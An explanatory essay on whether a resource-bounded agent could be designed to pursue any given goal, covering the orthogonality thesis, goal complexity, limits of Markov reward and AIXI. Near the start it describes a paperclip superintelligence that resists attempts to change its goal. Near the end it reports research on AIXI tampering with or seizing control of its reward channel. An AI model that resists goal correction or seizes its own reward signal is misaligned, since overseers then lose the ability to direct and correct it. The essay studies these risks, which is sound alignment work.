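# Can a resource-bounded agent be designed to realise any given goal?

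## The question and the terms it needs

A resource-bounded agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it observes and steers towards some outcomes rather than others, using a fixed amount of memory, computing time and energy. Every animal is one, and so is any robot an engineer could build. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how wide a range of goals such an agent could have. One answer is that for almost any goal, some resource-bounded agent could pursue it well. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) gives the best-known argument for this answer, in which an imagined designer with unlimited computing power selects the agent.

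The stock example is an agent whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field) that has this goal and resists any attempt to change it. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, measures the agent's success by the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe.

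People who disagree about whether anyone could design a resource-bounded agent to realise any given goal often mean different things by "could", and sometimes by "agent" and "goal" too.

### Agents, goals and limits

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), describe an agent at two levels. From outside, it is a function from everything it has perceived so far to an action:

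f : Oᵗ → A

Here Oᵗ is the set of possible sequences of percepts up to time t, and A is the set of actions. The agent is implemented as a program on a machine M, which can run only the programs in a finite set L(M). This restriction introduces the resource bound. A function can be well defined even if no program in L(M) computes it in time to be useful. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

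A *utility function* gives each possible history of the world a number, higher for the histories that the goal favours. For the paperclip agent, the number is how many seconds each paperclip lasts, summed over all paperclips. An agent that is unsure what its actions will lead to can weight each history's number by its probability and choose the action with the highest expected total. Russell and Subramanian point out that no real machine can do this perfectly at every instant in a non-trivial environment, because the computation takes time. They propose a standard that a machine can meet, *bounded optimality*, which requires the agent to run the best program its machine can run, given the goal and the environment. The description of the paperclip agent still applies under this standard, because Arbital requires only that, of the actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the agent always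 prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

A finite set of programs always contains a best one, so every machine trivially has a bounded-optimal program for every goal with a utility function. That program may still be useless. The best paperclip program for a pocket calculator's chip, for example, presumably makes no paperclips. The dispute is about whether some limited agent pursues the goal *effectively*, which ranking programs against each other doesn't establish.

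Paperclips are this agent's *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake. Steel, electricity and a knowledge of metallurgy are *instrumental* goals, which it pursues because they lead to paperclips. The question is about final goals.

### Four senses of "can"

The paperclip agent is *logically possible* if its description contains no contradiction. An agent can meet this condition even if no computer could ever run it. One example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI maximises whatever reward signal it is given about as well as any agent could, but it is incomputable.

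An agent is *physically realisable* if the laws of physics and the available matter, energy and time permit it, whether or not anybody knows how to build it. AIXI does not meet this condition.

An agent is *findable* if a design process with limited resources could produce it. An agent that physics allows may still not be findable. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of a million bits, and no physical process can try them all. A program of that length might run on an ordinary laptop even though no designer could find it without something to narrow the search.

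Last, the agent is *buildable* if people could make it with current methods. Armstrong imagines a human society that spends a million years and vast resources designing an algorithm with a given goal. The algorithm is findable if that society would succeed, whether or not a laboratory could train it next year.

Anything buildable is findable, anything findable is physically realisable, and anything physically realisable is logically possible, but the converse is false in each case.

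### The orthogonality thesis and its versions

Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so that, with few exceptions, an agent could in principle have any final goal however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which does not require the ends to be sensible. Bostrom allows some weak constraints. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for a very complex goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He specifies in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and that it does not make it practically easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, even for people who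 already know how to construct the intelligence.

Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, so he restricts it to the claim that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence. He takes "can exist" to mean either that such agents could exist in theory or that people could build them. The theoretical reading covers two of the senses above. Armstrong begins with AIXI and its relatives, which are at best logically possible for practical purposes, and then asks for agents that could exist in the actual world, which is physical realisability. He introduces the unbounded planner at this point.

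Armstrong is more careful about building. In an earlier draft that he posted online, also called *General purpose intelligence*, he claimed that if people could construct human-level AIs at all, they could construct them with more or less any final goals. In the published paper he claims instead that there is "extremely little constraint" on the goals such AIs could have, and he says that his arguments make the full thesis more likely for buildable agents but do not prove it. Even this sense of "build" is looser than buildability with present methods and closer to findability, because it assumes an ability to make human-level AI that nobody had in 2013.

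Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. If aliens offered a fortune for every paperclip, he argues, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. The goal is therefore tractable, meaning that a feasible amount of computation can find effective actions. By contrast, no payment would help people make a cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe come out as zero as often as possible. The weak form is that, since the paperclip goal is tractable, an agent that optimises it exists somewhere in the space of possible designs. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and that pursuing paperclips for their own sake involves no difficulty beyond that of making them.

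Both of Yudkowsky's forms are about the space of possible designs, so they start from logical possibility, though the appeal to tractability already requires more than consistency. The strong form also makes a claim about difficulty, and evidence could count against it. Yudkowsky stipulates that "tractable" covers only the search for outward actions, so if it were especially hard for an agent to keep wanting paperclips, or to build successors that want them, that would count against the thesis and could not be defined away as part of the difficulty of the goal.

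All of these are claims about what is possible. How *likely* a combination of intelligence and goal is in the systems people actually make is a separate question, but the literature's wording has blurred the two. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post for the effective altruism community, objects that "extremely little constraint" reads most naturally as a statement that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any set of motivations, which Armstrong did not argue for. The post's author informally polled readers on what the thesis implies, and 14 of 16 chose the option on which intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny and the first question was ambiguous, but people who use the term do seem to disagree about what it means. *No Strong Orthogonality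 From Selection Pressure* (2026), a more recent dissent, separates the two claims. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, and denies only that realistic training, competition and self-modification would leave such a goal in place.

### Why it matters what intelligence implies

The practical question is whether an agent's high intelligence tells us anything about its goals. Armstrong wrote his draft to counter the instinctive thought that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and everything would be fine. He concludes that there are "no shortcuts" and that we have to find out what the AI's goals are or find a way to put them in. Bostrom likewise warns against assuming that a superintelligence would share the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence or scientific curiosity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) applies the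 point to trained systems, arguing that training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it has any particular final goal, including human welfare. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung answers a common objection by distinguishing skill at moral reasoning from the motivation to act on it. A superintelligence might reason about morality better than any human, and write excellent ethics papers, yet have no motive to act on its conclusions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disagrees with this separation of intelligence from values. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes the separation is absolute, whereas what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs.

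Yudkowsky concludes from the thesis that it is possible to build a nice AI, and that if people try and fail, the AI will not decide to be nice anyway. The thesis, which is about the space of possible designs, is a necessary premise for the first conclusion, but someone would still have to find such a design and build it.

### One agent for each goal, or one agent for all

"For every goal there is an agent" and "there is an agent for every goal" sound alike in English. In logical notation the difference is plain. Let G range over goals, A over agents and D over agent designs that take a goal as an input:

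∀G ∃A : A pursues G effectively

∃D ∀G : D, given G, pursues G effectively

The orthogonality thesis has the form of the upper line. Each goal may have a different agent, and these agents may have nothing in common, as with a thermostat and a chess program. The lower line requires a single design that works for any goal it is given. The lower line implies the upper, because one can take that design and fix its input to each goal, but the upper line does not imply the lower.

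The two claims also need different refutations. To refute the claim about agents, a critic must produce one goal and show that *every* possible agent fails at it, whereas a critic of the claim about designs only has to find, for each design, some goal that it handles badly. Yudkowsky gives an example of this easier kind. AIXI-tl, a computable variant of AIXI, can only optimise direct functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and it would be hard to rework it to aim at creating huge diamonds in the world. This counts against AIXI-tl as an all-purpose design, but leaves open whether some quite different agent could pursue diamonds.

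*General agents contain world models* (2025) studies the more demanding kind of agent. It defines a bounded goal-conditioned agent as a policy π(a | h; ψ), a rule that selects an action a given the history h and a goal ψ. The agent's ability is measured by a maximum depth n, roughly how many sub-goals a goal strings together, and a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. If δ is 0.1 and a perfect agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this agent succeeds at least 72 per cent of the time. A result about such agents covers a whole family of goals at once, and the orthogonality thesis does not imply that such agents exist.

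When resources are limited, the claim must also quantify over machines. It could mean that each goal has some finite machine big enough for it, or that one fixed machine is big enough for all goals. A fixed machine has only finitely many programs, but there are infinitely many goals, since "make exactly one paperclip", "make exactly two" and so on are all different. So some single program must be the best that the machine can run for infinitely many goals, which raises the question of which of those goals the program has.

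### Realising a goal and holding it

By Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a system ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, then making ice cream is one of its goals. The test is attractive because it doesn't require looking inside the system, so it applies to neural networks and evolved programs in which nobody can point to a utility function.

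It also covers too much. A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and few people would credit it with a goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, observe that one can describe every system with outputs as if it were pursuing something. On such a description, a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of setting it to 20°. Formally, any behaviour is consistent with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Abel and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone does not settle whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed, and that an observer has to add some further principle, which they regard as an arbitrary choice. That may be too pessimistic for the present purpose. Armstrong's demand for *very different* starting positions already rules out some cases,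 because a marble placed outside the bowl stays outside. But the observer still has to decide how different the positions must be.

It helps to distinguish realising a goal from holding one. An agent *realises* a goal if it brings about outcomes that score high on it across varied starting conditions, which is roughly what Armstrong's test detects. It *holds* a goal if an internal representation of that goal guides its choices. Bostrom means something like holding when he says that, for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, these may need to be functionally integrated with its decision processes. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives a fuller account, on which goals control rational behaviour and combine with one another and with new knowledge. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and also wants to avoid injury can form the goal of running it uninjured, and will train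 accordingly. Similarly, an agent that holds the paperclip goal has a reason to change the wire it orders if it learns that one alloy corrodes more slowly than another.

An agent can realise a goal without holding it for its own sake, or hold it that way and fail to realise it. If Yudkowsky's aliens paid people for each paperclip they made, those people would realise the paperclip goal very well, but only as a means to wealth, and they would stop when the payments stopped. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would realise nothing if it were stranded where there is no metal. For someone who only wants the paperclips, the difference may not matter until conditions change.

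## Goals that no bounded agent could have

No defender of the orthogonality thesis thinks that a limited agent could pursue every possible goal. Armstrong's version makes exceptions for self-referring goals and overly complex ones, and Yudkowsky excludes goals that contradict themselves and goals that dictate how the agent must think. The complexity exception covers almost all possible goals, but hardly any that a person would think of.

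### Goals about the agent's own mind

Armstrong's most technical example is an agent that wants to prove the "Gödel statement" of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of mechanical rules for proving facts of arithmetic fails to prove some true statement, and he showed how to construct such a statement. If we treat an agent as such a set of rules, its Gödel statement is one that it cannot prove. If a more intelligent version of the agent can prove everything the present one can, and more, then the present agent cannot prove that version's Gödel statement, because even the more intelligent version cannot. Becoming more intelligent doesn't make the goal achievable, because the goal then refers to a version more intelligent still.

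Another of Armstrong's examples, "I want to be much less efficient!", fails for a different reason. Like Bostrom's mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, an agent with this goal wouldn't stay intelligent, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent. Armstrong's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goal can exist, not which ones last, so this goal isn't strictly a counterexample, but he excludes it anyway. His wording also excludes some harmless goals, such as "become as intelligent as possible", which refers to the agent's intelligence just as directly. There is no obvious reason why an intelligent agent couldn't have that goal.

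It is also unclear how far this exclusion extends. Armstrong includes an indirect case, an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be much less efficient. Wanting to impress the neighbours is an ordinary goal that doesn't mention intelligence, and it becomes self-defeating only if the neighbours dislike intelligent machines. Cannon (2012), in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, makes a similar point against Bostrom, who had called the constraints on combining intelligence with goals weak. Cannon argues that innumerable purposes directly or indirectly undermine the agent that has them, and that such an agent cannot continue as it is. He adds that innumerable purposes are too complex for any given agent. That is true, but the thesis allows larger agents for more complex goals, at least up to the physical limits on the size of any agent.

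Yudkowsky's example of a goal that dictates the agent's motives is "Make paperclips for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips". An agent that values paperclips for their own sake breaks this condition however many it makes, while one that makes them for the sake of something else meets it but doesn't have paperclips as its final goal. Other goals of this type restrict intelligence more directly, such as "Win at chess without ever considering the opponent's replies", which forbids the search that chess programs rely on. Yudkowsky therefore limits the thesis to goals that don't single out a particular method of reaching them.

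A utility function scores whole histories of the world, which include the agent's own computation because that computation is a physical process. A utility function can therefore express goals about the agent's reasoning, unless we require the score to depend only on what happens outside the agent.

### Contradictory goals

Suppose Yudkowsky's aliens offered to pay people to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. No payment would make this possible, so Yudkowsky treats it as a goal that no agent could optimise. In a footnote, Armstrong takes the opposite view of a similar goal, which is to disprove modus ponens (the rule that lets one infer Q from "P" and "if P then Q") while staying within classical logic. He calls this "a perfectly fine goal for an intelligence to have". The agent would quickly realise that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians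 have occasionally tried to do.

The two writers seem to mean different things by having a goal. No agent can realise either of these goals, but an agent could hold one. For centuries people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a compass and straightedge. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved this impossible in 1882, but the goal had still guided what they drew. Limited agents are better placed to hold such goals than unlimited ones, because they don't see every consequence of what they know.

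Once an agent sees the contradiction, the goal can no longer guide it, because every possible history scores zero and no action is better than any other. No agent could pass Armstrong's test for having a goal by producing disproofs of modus ponens, since there are none. His footnote makes sense if "having" a goal means holding it. But his thesis is about agents that are effective at their goals, and no agent can be effective at a contradiction. Excluding these goals therefore doesn't weaken the thesis. Goals that are consistent but very hard to achieve are different, because some outcomes do score better than others.

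### Goals too complex to store or check

Armstrong also excludes goals that take five planets' worth of material to describe, and goals that take the agent twenty years to check each time it consults them. A counting argument shows how many such goals there are.

Suppose that n yes-or-no features describe an outcome completely, and that a goal labels each outcome good or bad. There are 2ⁿ outcomes, each with two possible labels, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible goals. Two features give 4 outcomes and 16 goals, and five features give 32 outcomes and more than four billion goals.

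If the good outcomes follow no pattern, the obvious way to store the goal is a table with one bit for each outcome. For 50 features, the table has 2⁵⁰ bits, or about 140 terabytes, which would fit on a shelf of hard drives. For 300 features, it has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, while the observable universe has something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even a black-and-white picture 18 dots wide and 17 high has more than 300 features. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) quotes a calculation from *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) that the table's entries outnumber the atoms in the universe once there are about 260 features.

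No code, including the weights of a neural network, can describe most goals in many fewer bits than the table. Suppose the table has N bits. Fewer than 2^(N−10) strings are more than ten bits shorter than the table, but there are 2^N goals, and each needs its own string. So fewer than one goal in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits.

The agent might instead compute whether an outcome is good, using a circuit of logic gates (AND, OR and NOT) that takes the n features as input and outputs one bit. This will not work in most cases, because most functions from n bits to one bit need about 2ⁿ/n gates. That theorem originates in Claude Shannon's *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949).

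Beame (2008), in *Circuit Size versus Uniform Complexity*, gives a short proof, which again works by counting. Take a circuit with S gates. Each gate performs one of three operations on two inputs, and each input comes from another gate, one of the n features or one of two constants. That leaves at most 3(S + n + 2)² choices per gate. Renaming the gates doesn't change what the circuit computes, and after allowing for this Beame finds that circuits of size S compute at most

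(12eS)^(S+1)

different functions, where e is about 2.718. To cover even a small fixed share of the 2^(2ⁿ) goals, this number has to be nearly as large as 2^(2ⁿ). Taking logarithms, (S + 1) × log₂(12eS) has to be about 2ⁿ. When S is near 2ⁿ/n the logarithm is close to n, so S has to be about 2ⁿ/n. For 50 features that is more than 20 trillion gates, and for 300 it is more than 10⁸⁷.

Beame also states a matching result by Oleg Lupanov, that no function needs many more gates than this. So for most goals the best circuit is hardly an improvement on the table. *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) explains that, as n grows, a circuit of size 2ⁿ/n takes about as many bits to write down as the table.

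Letting an agent realise the goal only approximately does little to reduce the size of the circuit it needs. *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (2025) extends Shannon's argument to circuits that only approximate a function. The required size shrinks roughly in proportion to γ², where γ measures how much better than chance the circuit does. Accepting a tenth of the advantage over chance makes the circuit about a hundred times smaller, but this only reduces 10⁸⁷ gates to about 10⁸⁵, which is still far too many to build.

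An agent with complete control over all 300 features could get round the counting argument. About half of all outcomes are good under a patternless goal, so the agent could memorise a single good outcome, which takes 300 bits, and bring it about every time. It would realise the goal perfectly while holding a much simpler one. But real agents can't control most of the world. If circumstances fix 299 of the features and the agent can set only the last one, the right setting depends on the other 299 in a way that has no pattern, so the agent again needs an impossibly large table.

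### Why the goals people name survive

So if every way of sorting the outcomes counts as one goal, almost all goals are out of reach. But people don't pick goals at random from that list, and the goals short enough to state are a tiny minority of it. At eight bits per character, at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ goals can be written in a thousand characters, while there are 2^(2⁵⁰) ways to sort outcomes with 50 features. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* makes a parallel argument about machine learning. Neural networks work well only for an exponentially tiny fraction of possible inputs, but because of the laws of physics, the images, sounds and text that people care about come from a similarly tiny fraction.

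A goal with a short name can need a long specification. The word "dog" has three letters, but a program that picks out dogs in photographs is much longer. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* questions whether the functions neural networks learn are simple, familiar ones, and whether an explanation drawn from physics carries over to recognising images. "Human happiness" may likewise name a goal only because the listener's brain fills in the rest. But brains are finite, so if a person can tell whether an outcome meets a goal, something the size of a person can store the goal and check it. This puts an upper limit on the complexity of any goal that people can recognise when they see it achieved.

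One can specify a goal that breaks the limit, with some contrivance. Suppose every way of sorting 300-feature outcomes into good and bad is listed in alphabetical order. The goal is to bring about an outcome marked good by the first sorting on the list that no circuit with fewer than 10⁸⁰ gates can compute. This description is short, and Shannon's theorem guarantees that such a sorting exists, but no physical agent could check every outcome against it. (Beame uses a similar trick, on a smaller scale, to prove a theorem of Kannan's.) Natural examples are much harder to find. According to *A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits* (2021), the best lower bound then known for an explicit function was barely above 3n gates, or about 900 gates for 300 features. "Explicit" has a technical sense here that excludes this kind of trick. Almost every goal is impossibly complex,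 but mathematicians had not yet proved this of any ordinary goal.

### What a reward signal cannot express

An agent must also be given its goal somehow. Armstrong argues that one can pair any "measurable" goal with a reward signal, which the agent receives when it achieves the goal. His statement of the thesis doesn't include this restriction to measurable goals. Someone might want paperclips to exist in a galaxy from which no signal will ever return, but nothing could trigger the reward for achieving that goal.

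Even measurable goals can be hard to express as rewards. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is usually *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the agent's latest experience. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies (here, ones that depend only on the current state), a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

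Their simplest example has two states and two actions. A robot alternates between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and presses the same button every time it enters a given room. The designer wants it to press a different colour in each room and doesn't mind which colour goes with which room. Let R be the total reward the robot collects in the second room if it presses red there, and B the total if it presses blue. Red-then-blue beats red-then-red only if B is greater than R, and blue-then-red beats blue-then-blue only if R is greater than B, so no reward function can meet both conditions.

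Abel and colleagues also checked how common such tasks are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, typically in environments with four states and three actions, and used an algorithm to test whether any reward function could express each set. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed by any reward function. There were more of these sets when the acceptable policies were less alike.

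*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a Markov reward can express a set of preferences over histories if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard axioms of expected utility, which require, among other things, that preferences have no cycles. The fifth, which is new, requires that adding the same experience before two possible futures can weaken the preference between them but never reverse it. The goal of the robot with the buttons breaks this axiom, since the robot should press blue after red and red after blue.

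Abel and colleagues gave another kind of counterexample, in which the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in what they do in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a goal, because both policies lead to the same histories. Rejecting it seems right if goals are about outcomes.

The robot's problem has an easy solution, which is to let it remember one bit, the colour it pressed last. A reward for pressing the other colour then expresses the task. More generally, for any preferences that satisfy the four standard axioms, a designer can set the reward at each step to the change in the utility of the history so far:

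reward = u(history after the step) − u(history before the step)

This always adds up correctly, but Bowling and colleagues point out that it may require a complete memory of the history, which a bounded agent might not have. So the limits of Markov reward are mostly limits of a particular format, and an agent can escape them by remembering more, if it has enough memory.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found that Markov rewards also exclude some goals people might well want an agent to have. With several objectives, a single Markov reward can rank policies correctly only when the objectives combine as a weighted sum. Except in degenerate cases, it can't express "do as well as possible on whichever objective is going worst". It also can't in general express caution, such as preferring a reliable 5 units of reward to a 50 per cent chance of 11. Nor can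 it express "you should always be able to return to the start" in a form that works in every environment, because this depends on what the agent *could* do, not only on what it does. A designer who already knew the environment could write a reward for that instruction, but would first have to work out every state from which the agent can get back.

The results depend on the strict requirement that a reward rank all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate show that if the task is only to follow one particular policy, with a fixed action for each state, some Markov reward always makes that policy the best. They use the stricter standard because an agent in a complex environment will rarely find the best policy. This standard is right for a bounded agent, since the ranking of imperfect policies determines which one it ends up with.

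None of this shows that agents can't have these goals. Skalse and Abate list existing algorithms that pursue many of them without a single Markov reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several reward signals together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, so the button task is only a problem for a single reward signal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* lists other ways to specify goals that can express more than Markov reward, including formulas in temporal logic (which can refer to the order of events) and small programs that produce rewards. These alternatives sometimes require more computation. For Armstrong's purposes, the limits of Markov reward are a reason for caution when translating goals into rewards, but they don't add to the goals that no agent could have.

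### Is the thesis true by stipulation?

Despite these exceptions, Armstrong's thesis can still make a substantive claim, as long as "feasible complexity" doesn't just mean "simple enough for some effective agent to have", which would make the thesis true by definition. We can measure the complexity of a goal without knowing whether any agent pursues it, by the length of its shortest description and the time it takes to score an outcome. If we set the limits at a gigabyte and a second, for example, the thesis makes a claim about every goal within those limits, and that claim could be false.

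Armstrong grants that the thesis may look too obvious to need defending, particularly to someone who doesn't believe in moral facts, but he defends it because some people deny it. His main example is András Kornai, who draws on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must act in accordance with other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. If Gewirth is right, no intelligent agent could turn people into paperclips. The paperclip goal is short, consistent and easy to check, and it doesn't mention the agent's mind. None of the exclusions covers it, so this is a real disagreement with the thesis.

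The exclusion for goals about the agent's intelligence is the easiest to abuse. Suppose agents that wanted paperclips always ended up losing their intelligence, for reasons nobody had foreseen. A defender of the thesis could say that the paperclip goal indirectly undermines intelligence, like the goal of impressing people who prefer dull machines, and add it to the exceptions. If defenders could always do this, no evidence could count against the thesis. Yudkowsky rules this out by insisting that any special difficulty in continuing to want paperclips would count against him. Armstrong can rule it out too, if "intrinsically" means that we judge a goal by its content, before we know what happens to agents that have it. The thesis then still covers the paperclip goal, and its defenders still have to show that an effective agent could have that goal.

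## How an unbounded planner would choose a bounded agent

To show that an effective agent could have the paperclip goal, Armstrong imagines someone designing it. The ideal agents he starts from are either impossible or need incredible amounts of hardware, so he gives one of them, which he calls a super-agent, the job of designing an agent that could exist. For the paperclip goal, the argument goes like this:

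1. Take a super-agent with unlimited computing power and time, whose goal G is to make as many paperclips as possible.
2. Give it the task of designing and training an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish G.
3. Because the super-agent is so intelligent, it picks the design that is most effective at G among all the designs our world allows.
4. That design is a highly intelligent agent with goal G.
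5. It doesn't matter that the super-agent is impossible. If it would succeed at its task, the agent it designs can exist.
6. None of this depends on paperclips, so it holds for any goal of feasible complexity that doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

The argument is sound in using an impossible designer to show that a possible agent exists. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can correctly determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop running. For any single program, though, the answer is either yes or no, so one of the two short programs "print yes" and "print no" gives the right answer. That program exists even if no one can tell which of the two it is. An impossible being who knew the answer could point to it, and it would still be an ordinary program. In the same way, the agent a super-agent chooses can be physically realisable even if no one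 else can find it.

The claim that the most effective design would be a highly intelligent agent, or even a very effective one, is weaker. That depends on what the planner knows and which designs it can choose from.

### AIXI as the planner

Armstrong's model for the super-agent is AIXI, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes in detail. AIXI deals with its environment in steps. At each step it outputs an action a, and receives an observation o and a number r, the reward. It doesn't know what environment it is in. It assumes only that some computer program generates the observations and rewards in response to its actions, and it takes every such program into account. At step k it chooses the action

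aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(oₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · W

where W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q such that U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The brackets after each max and Σ show which quantity varies, and m is the last step of the agent's life. The formula is easiest to read from the right, where W is the weight that AIXI gives to a complete history of actions, observations and rewards. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, q is a program that acts as the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Each q that outputs exactly the observations and rewards in the history when given the actions a₁ to aₘ adds 2^(−ℓ(q)) to the weight. A 10-bit program adds 1/1,024 and a 30-bit program adds about a billionth, so the simplest explanations of what AIXI has seen contribute the most weight.

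The square bracket is the total reward from now until the final step, m. For each action AIXI could take now, Σ adds up the results over every observation and reward that might follow. For each of those, max picks the best next action, and Σ and max keep alternating until step m. Finally, argmax returns the first action of the best plan.

This formula contains no goal, because the reward arrives from outside along with the observation. AIXI will make paperclips or play chess, depending on which its environment rewards. It is therefore a single design for every goal that has a reward signal, which is why Armstrong can use any G.

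AIXI is incomputable because W is a sum over infinitely many programs, and no procedure can identify all those that run forever without producing the output in question. A computer could approximate W from below by running more programs for longer, but it could not in general determine how close the approximation was.

Hutter also describes AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It searches through candidate agents, which are programs of at most l bits that take at most t computation steps per action. Each candidate outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward. A program that always printed an enormous estimate would win every comparison, so AIXItl admits only programs that provably never overestimate. To find them, it generates every bit string up to a set length and checks whether each one is such a proof. Then, for each action, it runs all the admitted programs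 and takes the action with the highest estimate.

AIXItl takes time of order 2ˡ · t to choose each action. Suppose l is 100 bits, about as much information as twelve typed characters, and t is one microsecond per program. Running every program of that length would then take about three million times the age of the universe. Checking the proofs beforehand would take even longer, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program.

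In effect, AIXItl does at every step what Armstrong's super-agent does once, which is to go through all the programs under a size limit and use the best. Hutter's summary of his result is, roughly, that if some computable program solves the problems of AI, then AIXItl solves them too, given enough time. The theorem covers only programs that can justify their actions with a provable estimate. Hutter doesn't try to prove that a good program exists within any particular limits, and AIXItl will not do well if there isn't one.

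### Where AIXI falls short

AIXI maximises the numbers that arrive through its reward channel, whatever causes them. If a counter on a factory floor generates the reward, AIXI has as much reason to tamper with the counter as to make paperclips, and tampering may be easier. In 2003 Hutter thought that AIXI would probably resist interfering with its own reward when doing so didn't help it survive, much as most people avoid hard drugs. But Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) write in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* that AIXI "cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks" because it eventually seizes control of its reward. If they are right, an AIXI planner would design an agent that could exist but would take over the counter instead of maximising paperclips.

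Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace AIXI's reward with a utility function over its whole history of actions and percepts. They prove that a best policy exists for any *continuous* utility function, which roughly means that events make less difference the further in the future they are. Without some such condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose an immortal agent can press a button once, and scores more the longer it waits but zero if it never presses. Whenever it plans to press, it would score more by waiting one more step.

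Their generalisation also requires the designer to decide what a history is worth if it breaks off. Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing percepts after a while, and one interpretation is that the agent has died. With ordinary rewards, the question is easy to miss because a dead agent collects nothing more. But a paperclip maximiser's paperclips would still exist after its death. These histories also contain only what AIXI does and perceives, so paperclips in a galaxy it never observes can affect the score only through evidence that reaches it.

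AIXI's choices also depend on which universal Turing machine U it uses, because a program that is short for one machine may be long for another. When the task is only to predict a sequence, changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no such guarantee. For any computable policy, such as never moving, they construct a machine that gives a large weight to the hypothesis that the world is normal while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after a single deviation. While AIXI follows the policy, it sees no evidence against this hypothesis, and if the hypothesis were true, testing it would forfeit all future reward. AIXI therefore keeps following the policy unless the reward it expects from doing so is already close to zero.

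Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory". This weakens Armstrong's claim from two years earlier that AIXI is more successful than any other agent up to a finite constant. AIXI is the best agent only by the standard of its own prior, so an AIXI planner with a bad prior could choose a terrible design and still be choosing optimally by that standard.

A better prior helps only to a limited extent. Hutter gives an example with two possible worlds. In one, an agent that outputs 1 at the first step receives the maximum reward forever, and an agent that outputs 0 receives nothing. In the other, the rewards are reversed. An agent cannot do well in both without information about which world it is in, however much computing power it has.

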